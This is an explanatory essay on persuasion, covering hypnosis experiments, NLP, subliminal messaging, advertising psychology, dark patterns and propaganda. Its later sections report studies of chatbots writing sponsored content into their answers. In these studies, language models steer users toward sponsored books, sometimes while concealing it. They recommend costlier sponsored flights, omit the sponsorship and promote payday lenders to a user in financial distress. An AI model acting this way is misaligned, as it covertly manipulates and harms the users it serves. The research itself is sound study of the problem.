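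Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, repeated Young's procedure with better controls at the University of Sydney. The US Air Force and the Human Ecology Fund, which later turned out to be a channel for CIA money, helped pay for the study. One group was six students who were very easy to hypnotize. The other was six people who had not responded to hypnosis in at least two sessions and who had to fool the hypnotist by pretending to be hypnotized. The hypnotist did not know who was pretending, so he treated both groups alike.

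The hypnotist asked each person to pick up a red-bellied black snake, one of Australia's most venomous, to take a coin out of fuming nitric acid with a bare hand, and to throw the acid in an assistant's face. An invisible sheet of glass protected the subjects from the snake. They plunged their hands into soapy water right after touching the acid, and the hypnotist secretly swapped the acid for a harmless liquid before they threw it. Five of the six hypnotized people attempted all three tasks. The sixth became so upset by a harmless lizard in a warm-up task that the session was stopped. All six people who were pretending to be hypnotized attempted all three tasks.

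Orne and Evans also tested people who were neither hypnotized nor pretending. When the experimenter acted as if he expected them to obey, five out of six performed both acid tasks, though two of those five refused to reach for the snake. He phrased the requests to another six as questions and conveyed that he expected a refusal. Three of them reached for the snake, and only one performed the acid tasks. University staff whom the researchers asked informally refused even to take out the coin.

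In interviews afterwards, nearly everyone who had obeyed said they had felt safe. They assumed that responsible scientists would have taken precautions, perhaps by removing the snake's venom. The pretenders' obedience undermines the earlier experiments, because if people will do these things without hypnosis, doing them under hypnosis is no evidence of its power. But hypnosis may still add something. With six people in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, and the hypnotized people reported feeling more passive and less worried about consequences than when awake. Orne and Evans concluded that their experiment could not settle whether hypnosis can produce antisocial acts.

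Orne (1972), in *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?*, argued that no laboratory experiment could answer this question, because subjects always know that the experimenter must keep everyone safe. He pointed out that both sides could explain away any contrary result. Believers can say that anyone who refused was not hypnotized deeply enough, and sceptics can say that anyone who obeyed secretly wanted to. He reviewed legal cases and found none in which hypnosis had led to a harmful act without a long and intense relationship that could explain the act by itself. He allowed that agreeing to hypnosis might make someone more likely to go along with certain requests, much as alcohol or a sexual relationship might. Fernández Aguado, in *Psychological Manipulation, Hypnosis, and Suggestion*, treats it as proved that hypnosis cannot make people do what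 they would otherwise refuse to do, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that nobody has shown it can.

Orne rejected the popular idea that a hypnotist can take complete control of a stranger. He cited a demonstration in nineteenth-century Paris in which a deeply hypnotized woman committed mock murders with rubber daggers and powdered sugar in front of a group of judges. After the judges left, some students suggested to her that she was alone and would undress, and she immediately woke up.

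### Hypnotic techniques in ordinary conversation

Milton Erickson, an American psychiatrist who died in 1980, became famous for hypnotizing patients through what sounded like casual conversation. A traditional hypnotist would say "you will fall asleep", but Erickson might wonder aloud whether the patient would fall asleep quickly or slowly, which takes the sleep for granted. Advocates of this technique, called indirect suggestion, think it provokes less resistance than an instruction. In a related technique, pacing and leading, the speaker describes things the listener can confirm, such as the chair under her and the sound of traffic, and then adds a claim she can't confirm, for example that she is starting to feel calm. In theory, her agreement carries over from the true statements to the new one.

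Controlled comparisons have not supported Erickson's preference for indirect suggestion, though the theory behind it is plausible. Steven Lynn and colleagues reviewed these comparisons in *Direct versus Indirect Suggestions* (1993) and found no advantage for indirect wording in the best-designed studies. Erickson may still have been an exceptional therapist, but his reputation rests largely on case reports, which can't separate the effect of his wording from that of his fame or his attention to each patient.

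In the 1970s Richard Bandler and John Grinder turned their observations of Erickson and other therapists into neuro-linguistic programming, or NLP, which trainers later sold to managers and salespeople. Bandler and Grinder taught that people think mainly in pictures, sounds or feelings, and that a speaker gains rapport by using matching words, for example by telling a "visual" person "I see what you mean". Tomasz Witkowski reviewed the research in *Thirty-Five Years of Research on Neuro-Linguistic Programming* (2010). Of 33 relevant empirical studies, 18 contradicted NLP's claims, 6 supported them and 9 were unclear. In 2012 Richard Wiseman and colleagues tested a popular belief derived from NLP, that liars look up to their right. The researchers found no such pattern, and people who were told about the supposed pattern were no better at spotting lies.

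Mimicry, one of the techniques used in NLP, has better support from research outside NLP. Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh reported in 1999 that people liked a stranger slightly more if the stranger subtly copied their posture and mannerisms. Rick van Baaren and colleagues found in 2003 that a waitress got bigger tips when she repeated customers' orders word for word. Neither result requires a theory of the unconscious. The customers, for example, may simply have been glad that the waitress got their orders right.

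### Subliminal messages

A subliminal message is too faint or brief for a person to notice, but her senses still register it. In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had flashed the words "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" for a fraction of a second at a time during films at a New Jersey cinema. He said that Coca-Cola sales had risen by 18% and popcorn sales by more than half. He never published the details, and in 1962 he admitted to a trade magazine that he had collected too little data to mean anything. Later investigators doubted that he had run the experiment at all.

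Canada's public broadcaster tried the technique in 1958, flashing a message 352 times during a programme to tell viewers to telephone. Calls did not increase. When the broadcaster invited the audience to guess the message, many viewers wrote that they had felt hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard of Vicary. In 1991, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported a test of self-help tapes with hidden messages meant to improve either memory or self-esteem. They gave the tapes to volunteers after switching the labels on half of them. The hidden messages had no effect, but more than a third of the volunteers believed they had improved in whatever the label promised.

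Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus found a real but narrow effect in *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies* (2006). They flashed the name of an iced tea, Lipton Ice, for 23 milliseconds at a time while Dutch students did a visual task, then offered them a choice between Lipton Ice and a brand of mineral water. Thirsty students chose the tea more often if they had received the hidden name, but the name made little difference to those who weren't thirsty. In a second experiment, the researchers made some students thirsty with salty sweets and saw the same pattern. The flashes apparently made one brand come to mind more easily for people who already wanted a drink and were about to choose, but did not create the desire for one.

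Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues reported in 2011 that the effect appeared only in people who did not already drink the brand habitually. The BBC staged a version in 2015 and found no significant effect. Lawmakers have nonetheless continued to ban subliminal techniques, most recently in the European Union's AI Act. Chatbot replies, however, are fully visible. If a chatbot recommends a sleeping pill because a sponsor paid for it, only the sponsor's role is hidden, so experiments with flashed words are little help in predicting how well the recommendation would work.

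### Does a chatbot act like a hypnotist?

Like hypnotists, chatbots can build rapport by being patient and attentive. Orne's legal cases suggest that a long relationship can strongly influence people, with or without hypnosis. Whether people form such relationships with software is more a question of emotional dependence than of trance.

Chatbots can also copy their users' vocabulary and tone. The most similar experiments used virtual characters. Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee reported in *Digital Chameleons* (2005) that a character was more persuasive when it copied the listener's head movements after a four-second delay. In 2016, Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton found that mimicry by virtual characters did not reliably increase trust. Copying head movements may work differently from copying vocabulary and tone.

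A hypnotist repeats a suggestion many times in one session to someone who is concentrating on it, while a chatbot could return to a theme for months. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that kept returning to a theme changed opinions very little, though it used arguments rather than suggestions.

Perceived authority is probably the closest parallel between hypnosis and chatbots. Orne and Evans's subjects put their hands in acid because they trusted the people in charge to have made it safe. Someone who assumes that a large company has checked its chatbot's medical advice may question that advice less for the same reason, without being in any unusual state of mind.

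Hypnosis and persuasion by chatbot differ most on consent. Fernández Aguado argues that people under hypnosis are free to leave whenever they like, and that this separates hypnosis from manipulation. A chatbot user can close the window just as easily, but she has no reason to if she doesn't know someone is trying to influence her. A hypnotist's client knows the hypnotist wants to change how she feels, and she has agreed to it. The woman with insomnia asked for advice, and if a sponsor shaped the answer, she did not agree to that.

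Nothing obvious prevents a language model from conducting an actual hypnosis session. The Harvard scale already uses a recorded voice, so the technique doesn't require a hypnotist in the room. In 2026 the American Society of Clinical Hypnosis offered therapists a course, *Practical Masterclass on Using AI in Hypnotherapy*, that covered using AI to write metaphors and suggestions, clone voices and make recordings for practice at home. But no published study appears to have tested whether hypnotic technique delivered by a language model changes what people feel, believe or do, so for now the word "hypnotic" describes chatbots only as a metaphor.

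### Does a chatbot resemble a hypnotized subject?

Riva and colleagues compare language models with hypnotized people rather than with hypnotists. On their account, both produce fluent behaviour automatically, monitor their own errors poorly and depend heavily on immediate cues. A model may confidently invent a fact, just as a hypnotized witness may confidently describe something that never happened. A prompt that begins "You are an expert biologist" sets the scene for a model much as a hypnotist's words do for a subject. If the analogy is right, the user makes the suggestions, so it provides no evidence that models can hypnotize people.

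Riva and colleagues argue by analogy and report no experiment of their own. They also overstate the strength of some of the hypnosis research they rely on. They write that hypnotic suggestions can override a person's moral and personal goals, but Orne and Evans found that the classic experiments had failed to show this. They treat hypnosis as a state of suppressed monitoring, although researchers still dispute whether it is a distinct state. If hypnotized people are partly playing a role they understand, they know more about what they are doing than the analogy implies.

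The comparison does highlight the risk that a user who asks a leading question will get her own assumption back in confident prose and take it for independent advice. If the woman asks why her sleeping pill is making her forgetful, a model that accepts the premise will explain how the pill does this, even though the cause might be lack of sleep. Riva and colleagues expect large models with extensive safety training to be less suggestible than small ones. If they are right, developers can reduce a model's suggestibility through training, whereas suggestibility in people is stable and partly inherited.

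## Advertising, from sales technique to sponsored chatbot answers

Most advertising is easy to recognize. If the maker of a sleeping pill rents a billboard, sponsors a podcast and pays a doctor to appear in a video, a woman with insomnia will know that all three are advertisements. She may still buy the pill, though a single advertisement usually has little effect. In 2026 OpenAI began selling advertising space in ChatGPT, and researchers began testing what happens when a chatbot promotes products in the answer itself, where she might not recognize the advertisement.

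### Attention, repetition and association

An advertisement can't influence people who ignore it, so advertisers use faces, jokes, bright colours and loud sounds to catch their attention. None of these gives any information about the product. A joke can even hurt sales if people remember it and forget the brand.

Repetition makes a brand familiar, and people tend to like familiar things. The psychologist Robert Zajonc reported in 1968 that people rated nonsense words more favourably the more often they had seen them. Repetition can also make claims more believable. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to judge lists of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The students came to rate the statements that appeared every time as more likely to be true, whether or not they were. A slogan such as "the sleep aid doctors trust" can therefore gain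 credibility without any evidence.

Association means pairing a product with something people already like. In a 1982 experiment, Gerald Gorn showed students a picture of a coloured pen while playing music. When he played songs from the film *Grease*, 79% later chose a pen of the colour they had seen, compared with 30% when he played music that most of them disliked. James Kellaris and Anthony Cox could not reproduce the result in 1989. The general idea has better support. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies in 2010 and found that pairing something with pleasant or unpleasant things shifted people's liking for it by about half a standard deviation. Most of these were laboratory studies, where nothing competes for people's attention.

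Marketing researchers distinguish rational appeals, which give reasons such as a lower price or a longer battery life, from emotional appeals, which evoke joy, nostalgia or fear. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to advertisements that language models write. The distinction doesn't separate honest advertising from manipulation, because a rational appeal can rely on a false price comparison and an emotional appeal can evoke a justified fear.

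### Cialdini's principles

The psychologist Robert Cialdini trained with salespeople and fundraisers to learn how they got people to say yes. In *Influence* (1984) he sorted their methods into six principles: reciprocity (returning favours), consistency with earlier commitments, social proof (doing what others do), liking, authority and scarcity. Cialdini argued that people follow these principles almost automatically because they usually lead to good decisions. A busy restaurant is often better than an empty one, and doctors usually know more about medicine than their patients. A seller can exploit this habit by supplying the cue without the fact that usually goes with it.

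| Principle | Example | When it gives a reason | When it exploits a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | "Only three packs left" | Stock really is low and she already wants the pill | The website shows every visitor the same number |
| Social proof | "Two million people use it" | The users could tell whether it worked | They bought it because of the same slogan |
| Authority | A doctor recommends it | The doctor knows the trials and is free to criticize the pill | An actor is wearing a white coat |
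| Reciprocity | A free sample | Trying it shows her whether it helps | She buys a pack because she feels indebted |

Reciprocity gives people the weakest reasons to buy. In a 1971 experiment by Dennis Regan, people bought about twice as many raffle tickets from a stranger who had first brought them an unrequested Coca-Cola, although the drink didn't make the tickets any better. Scarcity can also mislead. Stephen Worchel and colleagues found in 1975 that people wanted a biscuit more if it came from a jar of two than from a jar of ten, but didn't think it tasted any better.

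Social proof more often gives people useful information, though its effect varies. In an American hotel, Noah Goldstein, Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius found that 35% of guests reused their towels after reading an ordinary environmental appeal and 44% after reading that most guests did so. Gerd Bohner and Lena Schlüter found no such increase in two German hotels in 2014.

### How much advertisements change what people do

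Television advertising sells less than its cost might suggest. In a 2021 study, Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman estimated its effect on sales of 288 American consumer brands. For a typical brand, doubling the advertising would raise sales by only 1 or 2%. More than 80% of the brands were losing money on the last dollars they spent. Advertising can still be profitable overall, since a small percentage of a large brand's sales is a lot of money.

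Political advertisements have similarly small effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 survey experiments with 34,000 Americans, mostly during the 2016 presidential campaign. They showed randomly chosen groups one or more of 49 real advertisements and compared their opinions with those of people who had watched an unrelated commercial. On average, an advertisement moved opinions of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one viewer in twenty moving one point. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. Effects differed little between attacks and positive messages, or between Democratic and Republican viewers. This suggests that campaigns can't achieve large effects simply by finding the right message for each audience, though even a small effect could matter in a very close election.

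Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) reported more promising results from targeting by personality. Facebook didn't let advertisers target people by personality directly, so the researchers targeted users who had "liked" pages that extraverts or introverts tend to like. They advertised a beauty retailer to more than three million women. The version for extraverts showed a woman dancing in a crowd, and the one for introverts had the slogan "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Women who saw the version that matched their personality were about 50% more likely to buy something. But the increase was tiny in absolute terms, because the whole campaign produced only 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 women reached.

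Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the study by Matz and colleagues was not a true randomized experiment. Facebook's software shows each advertisement to the users it predicts will respond, so the women who saw one version may have differed from those who saw the other in ways unrelated to whether the advertisement matched their personality. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results, since matching had helped across several campaigns. Only an experiment that randomly assigned people within each personality group to see one version or the other could settle the dispute.

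The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica made personality targeting notorious. It violated people's privacy by obtaining data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a quiz that about 270,000 people had taken. It worked for Ted Cruz's and Donald Trump's campaigns before the 2016 election. Its executives boasted of psychological profiling, but Trump's staff said they had not used its personality profiles. Britain's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that the company had mostly used standard commercial methods and that some of its own staff doubted its claims. Nobody has published a sound measurement of its effect on votes. Even if matching political advertisements to personality had increased their effect by half, Coppock's estimate of 0.7 points would have risen to only about one point.

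### Dark patterns

Dark patterns have much larger measured effects than advertisements, perhaps because people encounter them at the moment of decision. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz (2021) offered American adults an identity theft protection plan and randomly varied the screens they saw. With plain "accept" and "decline" buttons, 11.3% accepted. A mild version offered "accept and continue (recommended)" and "other options", and made people who declined choose a statement such as "I do not want to protect my data or credit history". Acceptance rose to 25.8%. An aggressive version added several warning screens, each of which people could not skip for ten seconds, and 41.9% accepted.

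Raising the monthly price from $8.99 to $38.99 made no significant difference, which suggests that many people were not weighing the plan's costs and benefits. The aggressive version annoyed people, but the mild one provoked little resentment, so a company could use it without losing much goodwill. People with less education were more likely to give in to the mild version. In another experiment, hiding information, asking trick questions and making refusal tedious worked especially well. But the experiments ended at sign-up, and some people would probably have cancelled when the first bill arrived.

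### When the advertisement is part of the answer

Readers can ignore a banner beside a chatbot's answer or block it with software. An advertisement written into the answer is much harder to separate from the advice, because the same model generates the explanation of the problem, the selection of products and the description of each one.

Newspapers have long sold something similar called "native advertising", advertisements designed to look like articles. As Heineking and colleagues explain, these work better when readers don't recognize them, so some publishers make the required labels as inconspicuous as possible. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can write a new advertisement for each conversation.

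Computer scientists have proposed two kinds of auction for selling space in answers. In one, advertisers bid for a position, such as a paragraph, and a language model writes the winner's message there. In the other, they bid to influence the model's choice of each word. Suppose a neutral model gives the pill's name a 20% chance of coming next and the manufacturer's own model gives it 90%. If the manufacturer's bid buys a quarter of the influence, a simple weighted average is

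0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 90% = 37.5%

The name becomes almost twice as likely to appear. A designer can limit how far bids move the answer from the neutral answer. But word-by-word bidding may bias a whole answer without leaving any identifiable advertisement to label.

### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI has taken a more conventional approach. It began showing advertisements to American users on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company labels advertisements, keeps them visually separate from ChatGPT's answers and does not let them influence those answers. Only adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see them. OpenAI selects them using the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's responses to earlier advertisements, and gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of clicks. It does not show advertisements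 near conversations about health, mental health or politics, so the woman should not see the pill advertised beside an answer about insomnia.

Advertising in ChatGPT has grown quickly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published in October 2026, reported more than 100,000 advertisers and a total of 89 countries. The number of advertisers was up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. At August's rate, annual revenue was $1 billion, or roughly a dollar per weekly user. OpenAI hopes for $100 billion a year by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026), which would be more than $80 for each of its current 1.2 billion weekly users. Advertisers' results are less clear. OpenAI cites an online retailer that earned three times what it spent, but MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*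 (2026) notes that agencies had complained of poor performance days before the revenue announcement.

OpenAI said in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored chatbots that users can talk to after clicking an advertisement. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), a language model already interprets what users want over several messages and runs the auction for advertising space. OpenAI maintains that answers remain independent, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

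Other companies started earlier. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, began experimenting with advertisements in 2024 and that Microsoft added them to Copilot a few months later. By January 2026 they were also appearing in Google's AI Mode for search and Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus. Google may also add them to its main chatbot, Gemini. In December 2026, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind was recruiting an engineering director to build advertising that would draw on several messages in a user's chat.

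### An experiment with sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a chatbot promotes products in its answers. They asked 2,012 Americans who read ebooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, and the participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software randomly chose a fifth of the books shown to each person to be the sponsored ones. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

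One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. Everyone else talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and showed five books at a time. For some people, the chatbot put the sponsored book first and described all five neutrally. For others, the researchers instructed it to persuade them to choose the sponsored book. Some of these people saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, some used a chatbot that was also told to hide what it was doing, and some had neither condition.

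| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

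Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose sponsored books. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised that share by 34 percentage points, and the five models did not differ significantly. Labels may have reduced the effect slightly, but the 5.7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The detection score measures what share of the books a person named as promoted were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of people in the ordinary persuasion condition said they had noticed bias, but those who did could usually identify the promoted books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that some people saw the labels without concluding that the chatbot's descriptions were biased, so the score of 35.1% with labels doesn't mean that most people overlooked them.

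The researchers used three language models to identify tactics in the transcripts. The chatbots rarely lied. They praised the sponsored books highly and connected them to the reader's tastes, while describing the other books more flatly and with more caveats. People were especially likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had talked down the alternatives, but this doesn't show that the tactic caused the choice, because the chatbots chose when to use it. Chatbots told to conceal their aim talked down the alternatives less and tailored their praise less to the reader, which probably explains much of the drop to 40.7%.

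These effects are much larger than those of political advertisements, but the choice was much easier to influence. The books cost participants nothing, and all of them came up in response to participants' own requests. About two-thirds later exchanged their book for one dollar, although the average book cost $7.40. People who would give up a book for a dollar probably didn't care much which one they had chosen. An expensive or familiar product might be harder to sell this way. But a real advertiser could match products to people instead of promoting them at random, which might make persuasion more effective.

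### Did the chatbot manipulate people who kept their books?

Participants whom the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their books about as often as everyone else. The researchers then told everyone the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored, and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. In the persuasion conditions, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction.

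However, participants could exchange the book only for a dollar, not for another book. A reader might prefer the sponsored novel to a dollar and still wish she had chosen the one the chatbot dismissed. Learning which books were sponsored also wouldn't give her a fair description of the others. So keeping the book is only weak evidence that she would have chosen it without the sales pitch.

Suppose she really is happy with it. Philosophers such as John Christman hold, roughly, that a preference is a person's own if she would not reject it after reflecting on how she acquired it. By that test, the chatbot did not violate her autonomy. The problem with this test is that two people could receive identical messages, learn the same facts afterwards and react differently, and the chatbot would then have wronged only the one who minded.

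Under the accounts of manipulation compared earlier, whether people were manipulated doesn't depend on how they react later. If manipulation is hidden influence, the chatbot manipulated people who followed its unlabelled promotion without noticing it, even if they were later content. Susser and colleagues' martini drinker was also manipulated, though he ended up better off by his own standards. If manipulation is indifference to reasons, labelled promotion was manipulative too, because the promoted book was chosen at random and nobody had checked whether it suited the reader. Most plausibly, the chatbot manipulated the people it steered secretly but did most of them little harm. The same methods could do great harm if a chatbot used them to sell high-interest loans.

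### Models caught between user and sponsor

Salvi and colleagues instructed their chatbots to persuade, while *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 23 models would favor a company over its customer when given only a suggestion. The researchers asked each model to act as a booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines and wanted it to prioritize their flights. A customer then asked for help choosing between a sponsored flight and a similar unsponsored one at about half the price.

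Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. To explore this difference, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth, *w*, and the commission rate, *r*, and fitted the equation

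log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *α* + *β*(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + *γrc*ₛ

Here *c*ₛ is the price of the sponsored flight and *c*ₙ the price of the other one. *α* is a model's general leaning towards the sponsor, *β* its sensitivity to the extra cost as a share of the customer's wealth, and *γ* its sensitivity to the commission. If the flights cost $1,300 and $600, the extra $700 is 35% of the customer's wealth if they have $2,000 and 0.35% if they have $200,000. Most models responded to the customer's cost, but less consistently to the commission. A model that spares poorer customers may still steer rich ones towards paying double, which they haven't agreed to by asking for advice.

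Wu and colleagues also had customers ask to book a specific flight that was not sponsored. All the models sometimes interrupted with a sponsored alternative, and Grok 4.1 Fast almost always did. The researchers detected no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. But when models mentioned the alternative, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and the price 21% of the time. Like the chatbot that lists only true findings in favour of a pill, they can mislead people by omission.

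The most worrying test involved a user in serious financial trouble. The researchers told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never mentioned these lenders, while the other models tested did so at least 60% of the time.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on twelve models, ten of which were not in the original study. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials, and the ten new models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any reply containing certain names or phrases, so they could have counted warnings as promotions, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the figures by less than two per cent. The new models also recommended the expensive flight in 47% of trials on average,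 though users could nearly eliminate these recommendations by asking for a neutral comparison first. The rates depend on how researchers grade the answers. In an early version of the replication, a fault in the automated grading produced a rate of 4.7% where the original results implied about 65%.

Both experiments are closer to what an airline or shop might do with its own assistant than to how OpenAI sells advertisements, since OpenAI does not ask ChatGPT to favour sponsors in its answers. Sponsored Agents could raise similar problems. Instructions from the operator can help, but not reliably. When Wu and colleagues told the models to consider only the customer's interests, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore want companies to test each chatbot before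 using it for advertising, and argue that websites share responsibility with the developer for what the model recommends.

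## Propaganda and AI-made influence campaigns

Propaganda is organized communication meant to lead a large audience to a conclusion or action that someone has chosen in advance. Propagandists want people to support a government, a war or a cause, or to turn against a rival, while advertisers mostly want them to buy something. The word "propaganda" comes from the name of a body that Pope Gregory XV founded in 1622 to spread the Catholic faith. It became an insult largely after the First World War, when the public learned how many atrocity stories governments had exaggerated or invented.

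### Propaganda, advertising and education

Edward Bernays, an American publicist, defended the practice in *Propaganda* (1928). He argued that voters cannot study every question, so a democracy needs people who organize opinion for them, mostly out of sight. His career shows how close propaganda can come to advertising. In 1929 he was working for the American Tobacco Company, which wanted more women to smoke. He arranged for young women to light cigarettes as "torches of freedom" during New York's Easter parade, and newspapers reported a protest for women's equality. Unlike people who see a cigarette advertisement, readers of this story did not know that a tobacco company was behind it.

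The French sociologist Jacques Ellul used the word "propaganda" much more broadly in a 1962 book. He distinguished propaganda of agitation, which stirs people to fight or revolt, from propaganda of integration, which teaches them to fit into their society through schools, films and news. He thought propaganda worked by surrounding people for years, and that it aimed at action more than belief because people who have acted will find reasons for what they did. He also thought educated people were especially vulnerable, since they absorb so much second-hand information and feel obliged to have an opinion on everything. Ellul's account is hard to test because his definition covers nearly all modern communication.

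Teachers, like propagandists, want people to believe things, but education gives students the means to check what they hear and to reject it. By that standard, a school can produce propaganda. Davide Cantoni and colleagues studied a new curriculum that China introduced province by province from 2004. Students who used the new textbooks trusted the government more and were more sceptical of free markets, as officials had intended.

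The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, founded in New York in 1937, taught Americans to recognize seven propaganda devices. The examples here come from an imaginary war.

| Device | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name-calling | A bad label replaces an argument | Opponents of the war are "traitors" |
| Glittering generality | A fine word replaces an argument | The war is for "freedom" |
| Transfer | A respected symbol lends its prestige | A bishop blesses the tanks |
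| Testimonial | A well-known person endorses the cause | A footballer urges men to enlist |
| Plain folks | The speaker poses as an ordinary person | The minister eats in a factory canteen |
| Card stacking | The speaker selects facts that favour one side | Newspapers report only the enemy's massacres |
| Bandwagon | Everyone else seems to have joined | "The whole town has signed up" |

None of the devices requires lying, and honest campaigners use most of them. People can use the list to notice when someone is trying to influence them, but not to judge whether the war is justified.

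### Repetition, apparent consensus, hidden sources and distraction

Repeated statements seem truer, as Lynn Hasher's students showed. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth (Dash, Xu and colleagues, *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, 2025). Knowing the facts gives limited protection. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repeating the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots made it seem truer, even to people who knew what a kilt was. But Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2018 that repetition did not make absurd claims seem truer, such as the claim that the Earth is a perfect square.

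Repetition can also create false social proof. Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues found in 2007 that an opinion stated three times by one member of a group seemed almost as widespread as one stated by three different members.

Propagandists often post the same text from many accounts, which readers and platforms can spot. Dash and colleagues tested whether rewording the text with AI would make it more effective. They took posts from two American campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 election had been stolen and the other that an elite was using Covid-19 for profit and power, and had ChatGPT paraphrase them. Then they showed 1,200 people identical posts, paraphrased posts or control posts. Neither version significantly increased belief in the claims overall, though an exploratory analysis suggested that the paraphrases worked better on Republicans, who were already more likely to believe the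 claims. The paraphrases did make people think more of the public agreed. The identical posts had about two-thirds as large an effect on perceived agreement, which was not statistically significant, but neither was the difference between the two versions. Rewording may help propagandists more by hiding a campaign than by making it persuasive, since the AI-text detectors the researchers tried failed to recognize the paraphrases.

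Hiding the source gets a message to people who would distrust its author. In 1983 an Indian newspaper with links to Soviet intelligence printed an anonymous letter claiming that the Pentagon had created AIDS. Soviet media later cited the newspaper, and within a few years the story had appeared in dozens of countries, often in local papers whose readers had no reason to suspect a Soviet source.

Propagandists can also avoid an argument by changing the subject. In 2017, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts used leaked emails from a Chinese district's propaganda office to estimate that the government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. The posts rarely answered critics. Most praised the country or the Communist Party, often in bursts when officials feared protest.

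### A measured case: German radio before and after 1933

Propaganda's effect is usually hard to measure because the whole country hears it at once. German radio was an exception. Reception depended on the distance to a transmitter and the terrain in between, so Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) compared places with good and poor reception.

From 1929 the Weimar government broadcast political news that favoured it, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where radio reception was good. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took control of the radio. By the election of 5 March, five weeks later, radio was helping the Nazis. Places with good reception may have differed from others in unmeasured ways, but such differences are unlikely to explain why the effect reversed within five weeks.

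Under the Nazi dictatorship, radio broadcasts led to more denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, but to fewer where antisemitism had historically been weak. The broadcasts therefore changed behaviour substantially, but the direction of the effect depended on what listeners already believed.

### What AI changes for a propagandist

Running fake accounts used to take many workers. Russia's best-known operation during the 2016 American election had a team of 400 people, who published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A language model can write 1,000 short posts for a few dollars.

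AI systems can also write propaganda in languages the propagandist speaks badly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a website that called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and the mistake apparently came from machine translation. ChatGPT had not written that article, but the operators used ChatGPT for their social media posts and told it to remove any sign that they were Russian.

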